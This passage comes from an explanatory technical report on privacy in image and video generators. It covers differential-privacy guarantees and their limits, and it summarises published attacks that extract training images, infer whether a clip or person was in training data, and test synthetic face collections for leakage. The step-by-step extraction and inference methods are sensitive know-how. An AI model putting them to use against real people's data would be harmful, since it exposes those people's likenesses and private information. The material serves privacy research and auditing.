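The guarantee in the same row also covers a detail that occurs in only one clip, even if that clip shows the newsreader. Suppose a whiteboard behind her displays a ten-digit phone number, and a model trained without that footage would draw it by luck in one clip out of ten billion. The formula for the true-positive rate also limits the trained model's chance of drawing the number, if we replace the false-positive rate with the chance of a lucky guess. If the number appears in one training clip, the ceiling for a single generated clip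 rises from one in ten billion to about 23 in ten billion. An attacker who generates a million clips has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the number by luck, and the formula gives a ceiling of about six in 10,000 after training on the clip.

Repetition also removes this protection. If the whiteboard is visible in five clips, the ceiling for a single generated clip is about six in 100,000. The ceiling rises to nearly 9% for ten clips and more than 99.9% for 20. A developer who cuts one interview into 20 clips may therefore leave the number on the whiteboard without a guarantee, even though it appeared on only one occasion.

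Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, is a large-scale example of a record-level guarantee and its limits. Google trained it from scratch under DP, on the same text as an earlier model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, states a guarantee with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. Long documents span several sequences, and short ones share a sequence.

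This text repeats, as footage does, because the developers sampled more heavily from better sources. The same document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. By the general rule, a sequence that occurs seven times has an epsilon of 14 and a delta of roughly 0.0009, which is about eight million times the delta in the headline guarantee.

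Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the model's public announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers resemble those of a model that never trained on the sequence. If many sequences contain the information, the model can generally provide it. They add that user-level DP would be better where data clearly maps to users.

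The statement describes the newsreader's position exactly if "sequence" is changed to "clip" and "fact" to "face". It is also a good model for a privacy notice, since it specifies the unit and what the guarantee does not cover.

Later tests fit this description. VaultGemma's developers found no memorised text when they tested it on about a million training samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, and a comparable Google model trained without DP completed 10.9%.

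### The dispute over related records

Group privacy deals with a known set of clips that belong to one person. Researchers have also debated the more general question of whether DP implicitly assumes that the records in a dataset are unrelated. If it does, it suits video badly, because clips from one programme share people, rooms and voices.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala opened the debate in 2011 with *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They wanted a privacy definition to hide all evidence that an individual took part in the process that produced the data, and they argued that one record can contain all that evidence only if the records are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the history of the debate and quotes both sides.

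Their example is a social network where Bob introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends on the site. Deleting Bob's own entries leaves the friendship in the data, although it would not exist without him. Similarly, in video, if the newsreader has a famous catchphrase, deleting her clips leaves the clips of comedians imitating it.

In a 2012 paper they went further and wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". Their 2014 version was more cautious, stating that when records are correlated, some differentially private algorithms let an attacker learn more about a sensitive fact than a particular standard allows.

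The designers of DP had never claimed to meet that standard. In the 2006 paper that introduced the name, Dwork wrote that a harmful disclosure could still occur, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

Tschantz and colleagues argue that the two sides were answering different questions. One question is about association, or how much the output reveals about a person, and the other is about causation, or how much the output would change if somebody altered one record. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a medical survey. Because they share genes, Byron's answer reveals something about Ada's health, so an attacker can learn about her from both records. DP limits what the output reveals about Ada to epsilon only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the others.

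The causal limit holds without that assumption. If an experimenter changes Ada's record and leaves Byron's alone, the effect on the output is at most epsilon. If the experimenter could instead change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both records might change, and the effect could reach twice epsilon.

The newsreader's face has the same role as Ada's genes, except that it affects 1,000 records. Altering one clip changes the output by at most the clip-level epsilon, but altering her face, or her decision to go on television, alters all 1,000 clips, so the limit is the group guarantee calculated above. Both sides would accept that calculation but disagree about whether it exposes a hidden assumption in DP or only a badly chosen unit.

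The causal account is more useful to a developer because it replaces a vague worry about correlation with an answerable question about which records would change if this person had stayed out of the data. But Kifer and Machanavajjhala are right about how people read privacy claims. Anyone who takes a clip-level epsilon as a limit on what a model reveals about the newsreader is assuming that her other 999 clips carry no information about her.

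The distinction also affects tests for membership. The 3.4% ceiling applies to telling apart a dataset that contains one particular clip and the same dataset without it. In practice, a company collects a whole channel or skips it, so if a clip is missing, the rest of the channel often is too. An attacker can then learn whether the clip was included by detecting whether the channel was, and the relevant row of the table is the one for the channel's total number of clips. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries et al., 2023) found that attacks can work much better when training records depend on one another than tests with independent records suggest.

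### What a person-level guarantee leaves open

If the developer makes the person the unit of privacy and links every clip correctly, the guarantee compares training with all of the newsreader's clips to training with none of them. The stated epsilon then applies to her directly, without being multiplied by k. Others could still learn about her or imitate her in several ways.

Differential privacy (DP) does not prevent inferences about a person from other people's data. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a study by Wang and Kosinski, who trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If they had trained it under DP, each participant would have known that taking part made little difference to the result. Anyone with the model and a photograph of a person could still use it on that person, whether or not that person had taken part. Refusing alone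 does not help, because the model would be much the same without any one person. People who object to such a model would have to persuade many others to refuse as well.

Dwork and Naor proved that, for any release that provides new information, an attacker with certain background knowledge could use it to learn a secret about an individual. No privacy definition can therefore rule out such disclosures completely while keeping the published result useful. DP avoids this impossibility by limiting only the extra risk from including a person's data, so a risk that is high without her data can stay high with it.

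Relatives are another gap, because a twin sister who presents a programme on another channel counts as a separate unit. The person-level guarantee limits the influence of each sister's clips, but leaving out one sister still leaves the other's face in the training data. As with Ada and Byron, a guarantee covering both sisters would have to treat them as a group of two, which doubles μ. Impersonators and artists who draw the newsreader raise the same difficulty, and there may be hundreds of them. A developer can add their clips to her unit, but must first decide what counts as showing her.

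The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. Many developers start from a model somebody else trained without DP and apply DP while adapting it to new footage. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected, so calling the finished model private can give a false sense of security. If the newsreader appears in the original data, a person-level guarantee for the adaptation stage does not limit what the model had already learned about her face.

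Finally, some generators accept a photograph as part of the request, so a user can supply a picture of the newsreader and ask for a video of her. The model may produce a good likeness even if its training data never included her, because it can use the picture and what it learned about faces in general. Differential privacy cannot prevent this, even with a very small epsilon and a carefully defined unit, because it limits only the influence of training data.

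## Extracting training images and clips

The figures in the last section are worst cases, so researchers test what a finished model leaks in practice by attacking it and looking for training data in its output. A close resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, since two photographs of a clear sky can match almost pixel for pixel by chance. Researchers also need a definition of a copy and evidence that the model would be very unlikely to have produced it without training on the original.

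Later work builds on the definition by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). An image is extractable if someone who does not have it can get the model to produce a picture within a fixed distance of it. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures' pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For large models they set the threshold at 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They also count how many training images lie close to the original, because a copied photograph that occurs once in the data is more worrying than a logo that occurs thousands of times.

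### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Their main target was version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million captioned images. The attack had four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every training image and use it to find the images with the most near-duplicates.
2. Take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generate 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all.
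3. Compare the 500 pictures from each caption with one another. Each starts from different random noise, so they should differ. If at least ten are nearly identical, flag the caption.
4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training images.

The third step provides the evidence of copying. It requires the training captions, which the researchers had because the dataset is public, but not the training images.

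"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports extracting 94 images from Stable Diffusion, about one for every 3,700 captions tried. Checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye raised the total to 109. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an almost exact copy of the photograph on her Wikipedia page.

Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, copied more. The same procedure recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. The researchers also tried the 500 images that least resembled the rest of Imagen's training data and extracted three, each of which appeared in the data only once. The same search on Stable Diffusion, with 10,000 unusual images, extracted none. A model can therefore copy an image that appears only once in its training data, at least if the model is large and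 trained for a long time.

### Duplication

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. The search favoured duplicated images, so this overstates how much the model's copying depends on duplicates. Still, 100 copies in 160 million images is less than one in a million. In a separate experiment, Nasr and colleagues inserted pictures of random noise into a small training set and measured how much the model had learned about each. Some pictures reached the maximum score after being inserted only twice.

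Removing near-duplicates from the training data reduced copying by only about 23% in a test on small models. The researchers trained the models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and generated about a million images. A strict distance threshold mostly matched blue skies and green landscapes, so they counted an output as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's neighbours. They found 1,280 copied images. After they deleted 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, they found 986.

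Duplicates also make membership tests less reliable. On CIFAR-10, an established membership inference attack detected about 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. By the formula in the last section, no attack could do this well on a model trained with a μ below about 2.9 per image. Averaging the attack over several noise samples and mirrored copies of each image raised detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 7% to 44%. The images that were hardest to detect all had duplicates, which make detection harder because removing one copy leaves another in the data. A developer who sees a low detection rate for such an image may wrongly conclude that the model has not stored it.

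Nasr and colleagues then tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. Training diverged every time, even at an epsilon of about 50, and a meaningful amount of either clipping or noise alone made it fail. These failures reflect their network and settings more than the method, since Dockhorn and colleagues did train small diffusion models privately. Their results don't show how much private training reduces image quality at larger scale, which a later section covers.

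### When copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale celebrity faces and checked their output during training. The models began to generate good faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image. A developer with a large dataset can therefore stop training once the model generates good faces and well before it produces copies. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

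Larger training sets delay copying even when each image is used as often as in a smaller set. The researchers tested this by training on the whole dataset at every step, and the time before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

Many hobbyists adapt a published image model to one face, object or artist using a handful of pictures, then share the result online. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recovered about 20% of the pictures used for such adaptations. They exaggerated the difference between the noise predictions of the original and adapted models, which pushed the output towards the new pictures. By default, they assume the attacker knows the training caption. Publishing a model adapted to someone's face may therefore expose some of the photographs used to adapt it.

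Some images are also at greater risk than others in the same dataset. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial strings built from nested parts, with no string repeated, in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. The models copied strings made of common parts first. Models trained on 10,000 CelebA faces copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rare ones. The outliers that Imagen copied do not contradict this, because Nasr and colleagues did not compare them with ordinary images that also occurred once.

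The models overproduced the common parts of strings before they copied whole strings. A test that looks only for complete copies can therefore miss the early stages of copying. If the pattern carries over to video, ordinary studio footage would be at more risk of being copied than unusual footage, even after the developer has deleted every duplicate.

### Partial copies

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports "template verbatims", which are generated images that copy most of a training image while some part varies. They appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

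*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes an attack that uses no prompts. It repeatedly adds noise to a picture and has Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, feeding each result into the next round. Most pictures drifted, but some stayed nearly the same for thousands of rounds. One of these showed a room with a yellow chair that online shops use as a backdrop for the art they sell, changing only the picture on the wall.

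A duplicate filter may keep all these listings because no two are identical. The newsreader's clips have the same structure, since the face, desk and backdrop stay fixed while the words change.

*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures partial copying by comparing the main subject and the background of each generated picture separately with the training images. The experiments used 500 prompts already known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 20 pictures per prompt, a single prompt could yield copies of up to 17 different training images. Methods that edit the model's weights to remove copying reduced complete copies but left many partial ones, especially of the main subject, which in a portrait is the person.

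Research on how models memorize images helps explain why different random starts produce the same picture. Text-to-image models predict the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture fits the prompt better. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) proves under simplifying assumptions that if the loss on a captioned training image is low enough, the prediction made with the prompt can reproduce that image from the first step. Exaggerating the difference then strengthens the effect.

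*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traced copying to a few of the components that connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. Weakening the three most prompt-sensitive components in each early layer greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three least sensitive had almost no effect. A company that runs its model behind a website could use this to suppress copies. This is not a privacy guarantee, because the weights depend on the training images as before, and anyone who downloads them can switch the suppression off.

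### Copying in video

A video generator can copy what a training clip shows, how things in it move, or both. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the two kinds of copying separately.

One study defines content memorisation as the replication of a training frame in any one frame of a generated video. The researchers compute an embedding of every frame with a network trained to recognise copied pictures, compare each generated frame with each training frame, and keep the highest similarity. A score above 0.4 counts as a copy. An earlier method joined the embeddings of all frames and compared whole videos, so it could miss a single copied frame. On 1,000 videos that people had labelled as copied or not, the frame-level score agreed better with the labels. Its F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the earlier method.

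The threshold is more lenient than the 0.7 that Wu and colleagues required for strict success on still images with the same copy-detection network, and taking the maximum over many pairs of frames raises scores. The threshold's agreement with human judgement is the better reason to trust it.

The test for motion memorisation compares movement, regardless of what the frames show. The researchers compute the optical flow between neighbouring frames, which assigns each pixel an arrow for the direction and distance it moves. They then measure how well the arrows in the generated video line up with those in the training video, average this over three successive pairs of frames, and take the best-matching stretch. A score above 0.5 counts as copied motion. Before scoring, they discard still shots and shots where everything moves in the same direction, as in a camera pan. Without this filter, the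 score matched human judgement poorly.

For prompts, they took 500 distinct captions from the most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a public set of about ten million captioned clips. They tested four text-to-video models trained at least partly on WebVid-10M, and RaMViD, which takes no prompt and was trained on UCF-101, a small public set.

| Model | Source of possible copies | Outputs with copied content | Outputs with copied motion |
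|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| ModelScope | LAION still images | 15.4% | not applicable |

LaVie's developers also trained it on 25 million private videos, yet a fifth of its outputs for these prompts copied WebVid-10M. Chen and colleagues could not check for copies of the private videos, so the table may understate how many outputs were copies.

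They justify measuring motion by pointing out that gait can identify a person. However, the four examples they discuss in detail are two rotating movements, a plane passing a road sign and a waving flag. These show that a model can reproduce a distinctive movement, but not that any model has reproduced a person's walk.

The last row of the table covers images that were not in the video dataset. ModelScope's developers built it on Stable Diffusion. When Chen and colleagues gave ModelScope prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion, 15.4% of the videos contained a frame copied from Stable Diffusion's training images. Earlier researchers had recommended starting from an image model to reduce the copying of video. As described in the last section, DP applied only to the video stage would not have covered those images.

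There is less evidence on newer models. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes experiments that kept CogVideoX-2b frozen and trained an added component on one clip, such as a flying butterfly or a spinning top. As training continued, the output went from unrelated videos to the general idea of the clip and finally to the clip itself. Because the experiment forces the copying, it shows how a newer model comes to reproduce a clip but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

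### Inferring a clip's membership from queries

An attacker may want to know whether a clip was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VidLeaks*, developed a membership inference attack that uses only the target clip and the ability to send prompts to the model. A public captioning model describes the clip, the attacker submits the description several times, and two signals measure the result:

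- Sparse reconstruction fidelity compares each generated frame with a few keyframes of the target clip and averages the best matches. Averaging over every frame worked worse, because most frames carry little information about what the model has stored.
- Temporal generative stability measures how much the course of the scene varies when the model answers the same prompt several times. Less variation suggests that the clip was in the training data.

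They tested three kinds of attacker. The best informed has some clips that were in the training data and some that were not, and trains a classifier on them. The second has only clips known not to be in the training data and looks for targets that deviate from them. The third has no example clips and adds the two signals with preset weights.

The table gives each attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%. AnimateDiff adds motion to a frozen image generator, Mira was trained directly on video, and InstructVideo was trained further on human preferences. The last column gives the AUC of a classifier that uses the clips but never queries the model.

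| Target model | Members and non-members | Non-members only | No examples | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 93.46% | 88.68% | 82.92% | 68.39% |
| Mira | 87.45% | 85.34% | 77.66% | 82.05% |
| InstructVideo | 98.04% | 98.17% | 97.01% | 75.27% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker with no examples detected 12.6% of members for AnimateDiff, 5.1% for Mira and 62.3% for InstructVideo. At the same false-positive rate, a μ of 0.5 for one clip would limit detection to 3.4%.

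The last column shows a weakness in the test. The members came from WebVid-10M or MiraData, the three models' training sets, but every non-member came from Panda-70M, so part of the attack's success may come from telling the collections apart. For Mira, the classifier that did not use the model outperformed the attacker with no examples, although the classifier had the advantage of labelled clips.

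Wang and colleagues reply that the difference between collections cannot explain their findings, because Mira has the largest difference and the weakest attack results. This is a fair argument against the simplest version of the objection. But a model trained on WebVid-10M also learns what its clips generally look like, which could bring its output closer to any clip from that collection, including clips it was not trained on. A cleaner test would use WebVid-10M clips that the developers left out of training.

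The caption results are another reason to doubt that the signals came only from stored clips. If they did, the original training captions should trigger them best, but on AnimateDiff the best-informed attack reached 89% with those captions and 98% with captions from a commercial model. It is possible, as Wang and colleagues suggest, that the newer captions draw out more of what the model has stored because they are more detailed.

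*VidLeaks* therefore shows that an outsider can often tell whether a clip comes from a collection used in training. It is weaker evidence that an outsider can tell whether the clip itself was used. The same difficulty arises when a company skips or collects whole channels, as described in the last section.

### Which models researchers can test

Researchers need the original to confirm a copy, so most of this work uses old models with public training data. Wang and colleagues left out CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan because their developers had not disclosed the training data. Lian and colleagues were still using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 in November 2026. Webster extracted images from Midjourney v4, a closed commercial system, so secrecy about the data does not prevent copying. Nobody can use these studies to estimate how often current commercial video models copy.

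The published rates also depend on the prompts. The 18% for ModelScope comes from captions of the most duplicated clips among ten million, and a user with an ordinary request would see copies far less often. Choosing such prompts makes sense when looking for weaknesses, but the resulting rates don't measure the share of a model's output that is copied.

Failing to find copies is weak evidence of safety, because the result also depends on the attack. A 2023 attack extracted 109 training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 2026 Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorized images from the same model without using captions.

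### Single records and near-copies

All these attacks look for a single image or clip, which is also what a record-level guarantee protects. Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph would generate a near-copy of it once in a billion attempts. With a μ of 0.5 per image, training on the photograph could raise that rate to at most about 19 in a billion. The attack on Stable Diffusion needs ten matches in 500 pictures, a rate of 2%, so it would almost certainly fail.

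With eight near-copies in the data, the ceiling is 2.3% and the guarantee no longer rules out the attack. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-copies.

Video training sets can contain near-copies even when nobody uploads anything twice. If a camera stays fixed on a newsreader throughout an interview, 20 clips cut from the footage may each contain almost the same frame. Chen and colleagues count a video as copied if it reproduces one frame, so by their measure the training set contains 20 near-copies of that frame.

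The newsreader's other 980 clips come from different days, so any filter for duplicates would keep them. A model could learn her face from them without reproducing any frame. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it generated a recognisable one. They did not count it as memorised because the closest training images were more than 0.3 away, over twice the threshold for a copy.

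## Detecting or recreating a person from other footage

Stable Diffusion could draw Barack Obama without copying any photograph of him because his features are much the same in all of them, and a model can learn what many pictures share without storing any one of them. Two methods can reveal what a model has learned about a person. In imitation, a user types the person's name and sees whether the model draws a recognisable face. In identity inference, an investigator takes footage of the person that the developer never used and checks whether the model handles it better than it would if it had never trained on that person.

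The noise in private training does not hide a shared pattern of this kind. Abadi and colleagues analysed a run with 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4 and a 1% sampling rate. In that run, each clip enters about 100 batches and can move the sum of gradients by at most C each time, or 100C in all. In any one direction, the noise from all the steps adds up to a standard deviation of 400C, four times the most that one clip can contribute. The newsreader's 1,000 clips could move the sum by up to 100,000C if their gradients all pointed the same way. Most of each gradient will come from other things, such as the lighting or that day's graphics. But if only 1% of its length lies in a direction that all her clips share, the shared part can reach 1,000C, or two and a half times the noise.

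### How many pictures imitation takes

For a famous face, imitation takes hundreds of training pictures, as Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, the latest version of their study of Stable Diffusion's training data. They looked for an "imitation threshold", the number of pictures at which a model begins to draw someone recognisably. The direct method would be to train a series of models that differ only in how many pictures of one person they receive. They estimate that this could cost $10 million even with an efficient search, so they compared different people within finished models:

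1. Choose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. The celebrities range from people with no pictures in the training data to Donald Trump, with about 362,000.
2. Count each person's pictures in the training data with the filtered caption search described earlier.
3. Generate 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts such as "X's face portrait" and 200 random starts for each.
4. Compute face embeddings and average the similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training pictures most like them.
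5. Sort the people by number of pictures and run a change-detection algorithm, which finds the count at which the average score jumps.

| Model | Images in its training set | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion | 400 million | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 |
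| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 |

The thresholds for faces run from 284 to 626, and those for art styles from 208 to 416. An earlier version of the study gave 234 to 527 for faces, and the figures for the same models have since risen by 2% to 29%. Verma and colleagues give the figure of 399 with an error of 3 in their table and 85 in their graph. The smaller number looks like the error of an average over 1,000 resamples and the larger one like the spread among them, so 85 is the better guide to the statistical error.

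Two checks broadly support the findings. The researchers trained models on new faces and styles, varying the number of pictures, and found thresholds within 10% of their estimates. In the earlier version, 15 volunteers rated the likeness of generated pictures of 40 celebrities. Their ratings closely matched the similarity score, but their verdicts disagreed with the threshold in about one case in six.

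Most of the evidence is still observational, and people with many pictures also differ from people with few in other ways. Politicians may have lower thresholds because they appear alone in about twice as many of their pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew the television personality Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 training pictures, only six of which show her alone. It drew the actor Thandiwe Newton well from what seemed to be 172 pictures, but another 12,177 had captions that spelled her name "Thandie". A developer who counted only the first spelling would have placed her well below the threshold, an error similar to splitting one person among several labels.

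Verma and colleagues estimate one threshold for a whole category of people, which is the number of times a person must appear in the training data before a model can reproduce them. They cannot determine the threshold for any individual, so their suggestion that a model cannot reproduce a person who appears less often is too strong. A user can also adapt the finished model to the face of someone who rarely appears in the training data, which can take as few as 20 pictures.

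None of the four models was trained with differential privacy. Its noise would probably raise the number of pictures needed, since it hides patterns that only a few records share, but the study did not measure by how much. The newsreader's 1,000 clips exceed every threshold in the table. The comparison is rough, because a clip is not a photograph and the toy dataset is much smaller than the models' training sets. Training set size alone does not predict the threshold, since the smallest set has the highest threshold for celebrities.

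### Inferring participation from other photographs

Imitation depends on the model connecting a name with a face. Many people have too few pictures for that, and some generators take no prompts at all. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, therefore looked for a trace in the way a model restores damaged photographs. They cover random parts of several photographs of one person, add noise, and let the model remove it. At every step they measure the distance between the restored picture and the original. The average distance μ_E and its variation σ_E, over all the steps and photographs, give the score

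S = exp(−(μ_E + σ_E))

The score is near 1 when the model restores the face accurately and consistently. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the researchers conclude that the training data included the person.

They trained three kinds of diffusion model on CelebA and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The table shows the results with eight photographs of each person.

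| Model | Accuracy on LFW | AUC on LFW | Accuracy on CelebA | AUC on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, the original design | 85% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| DDIM, which removes noise without fresh randomness | 82% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| LDM, which works on compressed images | 92% | 90% | 78% | 74% |

The higher success on LFW is plausible, because that set is about a fifteenth the size of CelebA and a model can fit each face more closely. But the experiment is hard to interpret, because Vora and colleagues describe their data split in two incompatible ways. In the formal description, they divide the photographs at random, so one person can appear in both the training set and the held-out set. Some of the people the test counts as absent would then have been in the training data. In the description of the experiments, they divide the people instead, with 4,500 from LFW in training and 1,249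 held out. This makes the labels correct, but if all of a person's photographs went into training, then any LFW photograph the attacker used to look for that person was a training image rather than a new picture.

There are other reasons for caution. Only 1,680 people in LFW have more than one photograph, so few could have supplied eight photographs. The text describes the attack on DDIM as barely better than guessing, although the table of results gives 82%. The score also lacks a reference point. Any model can easily restore a sharp portrait against a plain background, so such a portrait may score well whether or not the person was in the training data.

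The attacker also needs the model's weights, architecture and noise schedule. The attack therefore suits an auditor with the developer's cooperation, or anyone studying a published model, but not a member of the public who suspects a company of using her photographs. Vora and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a version that doesn't need this access.

They also report recreating people from a single photograph, with a success rate of up to 91.6% on LFW. They count a success when at least one of ten candidate pictures resembles a training image. But the attack starts from a partly covered photograph of the person that leaves features such as the eyes or mouth visible, so some of the resemblance may come from the input and not from the model's training.

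### Synthetic faces and their real neighbours

A generator can also reveal people through the pictures its developer publishes, even to someone who never queries it. Researchers have built collections of synthetic faces to train face-recognition systems without photographs taken from the web. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared the images in six such collections with the real photographs used to train their generators. They ranked every synthetic-real pair by the similarity of the face embeddings and inspected the 1,500 closest pairs for each collection. They counted a pair as leakage only when several observers all agreed, and they ignored pictures of children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart.

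All six collections contained leaked faces. Some synthetic pictures were slight alterations of a real one, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light. The creators of one collection, DCFace, had already deleted images that were too similar to the training data, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still easily found matches among its 100 closest pairs.

They also found that almost every synthetic face had a real counterpart that a face-recognition system would accept as the same person, even at a setting that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 10,000. They did not treat this as proof of leakage, which is reasonable because chance alone would produce such matches. CASIA-WebFace, the real collection behind several of these generators, has 494,000 photographs. At that error rate, an invented face would match about 49 of them by chance.

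In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) show how badly such counts can mislead. They tested nine synthetic collections with five face-recognition models. When they averaged the models' scores, every image in all nine collections appeared to leak from CASIA-WebFace, even though the generators of five collections had never used it. They call this "phantom leakage". The results also depended heavily on the model. When they compared the HyperFace collection with CelebA, one model flagged 0.3% of the images and another flagged 97.4%.

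Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, measures how similar strangers are to begin with. For each synthetic face, they find the similarity to the closest real face. For each real face, they find the similarity to the closest face of somebody else in the same real collection. The score is the percentage of random pairings in which the synthetic face has the higher similarity:

SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

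Here f_S is the distribution of the synthetic faces' similarities, and F_R(x) is the share of real faces with a similarity below x. A score of 50 means the synthetic faces are as close to real people as real people are to one another, and a higher score indicates leakage. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the score by adding real photographs to HyperFace, and the score rose in proportion to the number added.

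They computed it for single images and for whole identities, representing each identity by the average embedding of all pictures of that real or synthetic person.

| Synthetic collection | Real collection | Score for single images | Score for identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | 20.4 | 43.4 |

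Only the first three collections exceed 50 for identities. SFace2 and IDNet show no apparent leakage when individual images are compared, but they do when people are compared, so a developer who only checked these two for near-copies would miss the problem.

In CemiFace, five of the 55 pictures of each synthetic person are real photographs. Removing them lowered its identity score only to 89. The photographs came from WebFace4M, which the builders used to define the identities that the generator should draw, and not from the generator's own training set, CASIA-WebFace. A privacy guarantee for training the generator would therefore not have covered them.

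A Scaled Overlap score below 50 does not show that a collection is free of real people, because the score is an average. If 1% of the images in a collection were copies of real people, its score would rise by at most one point. DCFace scores 43.4, although observers had found real people in it two years earlier. Scaled Overlap is better for judging a whole collection, but checking the closest pairs by eye is still the better way to find out whether a particular person has leaked.

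### User inference in language models

The most direct test of whether fresh material can reveal a person's participation comes from text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, considered companies that adapt a language model to their customers' writing. The attacker has a few texts by one person, none of which the company used, and can ask the model how probable it considers each text. The attacker compares this with the probability under a reference model that had no access to the person's data, such as the original model before adaptation. For m texts, the attack computes

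T = (1/m) · Σ log(p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ))

where p is the adapted model's probability and p_ref the reference model's. A high T suggests that the person took part. Dividing by the reference corrects for bland text that any model finds easy to predict, which is the correction that the score of Vora and colleagues lacks.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters, on three text collections. They excluded some users entirely and reserved a tenth of each person's texts for the attacker, so the attack never used a training record.

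| Collection | What counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender's address | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| CC News | Website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

A user's share of the data and the distinctiveness of their writing explain most of these differences. In a simplified model of the attack, Kandpal and colleagues prove that the average T cannot exceed α · χ², where α is the user's share of the data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Enron senders have large shares, and their emails contain names and signatures, while Reddit users have small shares and write more alike. The average Enron sender supplied at least 0.7% of the data, while the newsreader supplied 0.1% of the toy dataset. But her face and voice may be more distinctive than an email style, so her smaller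 share does not necessarily make her harder to detect.

The attacker needs very little material. One fresh email per sender gave an AUC of 73% on Enron, and one article per website gave 62% on CC News, rising to 68% with 50 articles. The amount of a user's data in training matters much more. The researchers tested this with artificial users, which they created by inserting a repeated phrase into real users' texts. With a ten-token phrase in CC News, the AUC was 77% when each user had 100 training documents and close to chance when each had five. This supports capping the number of clips per person, although the researchers note that a cap suits only projects with many users and plenty of data.

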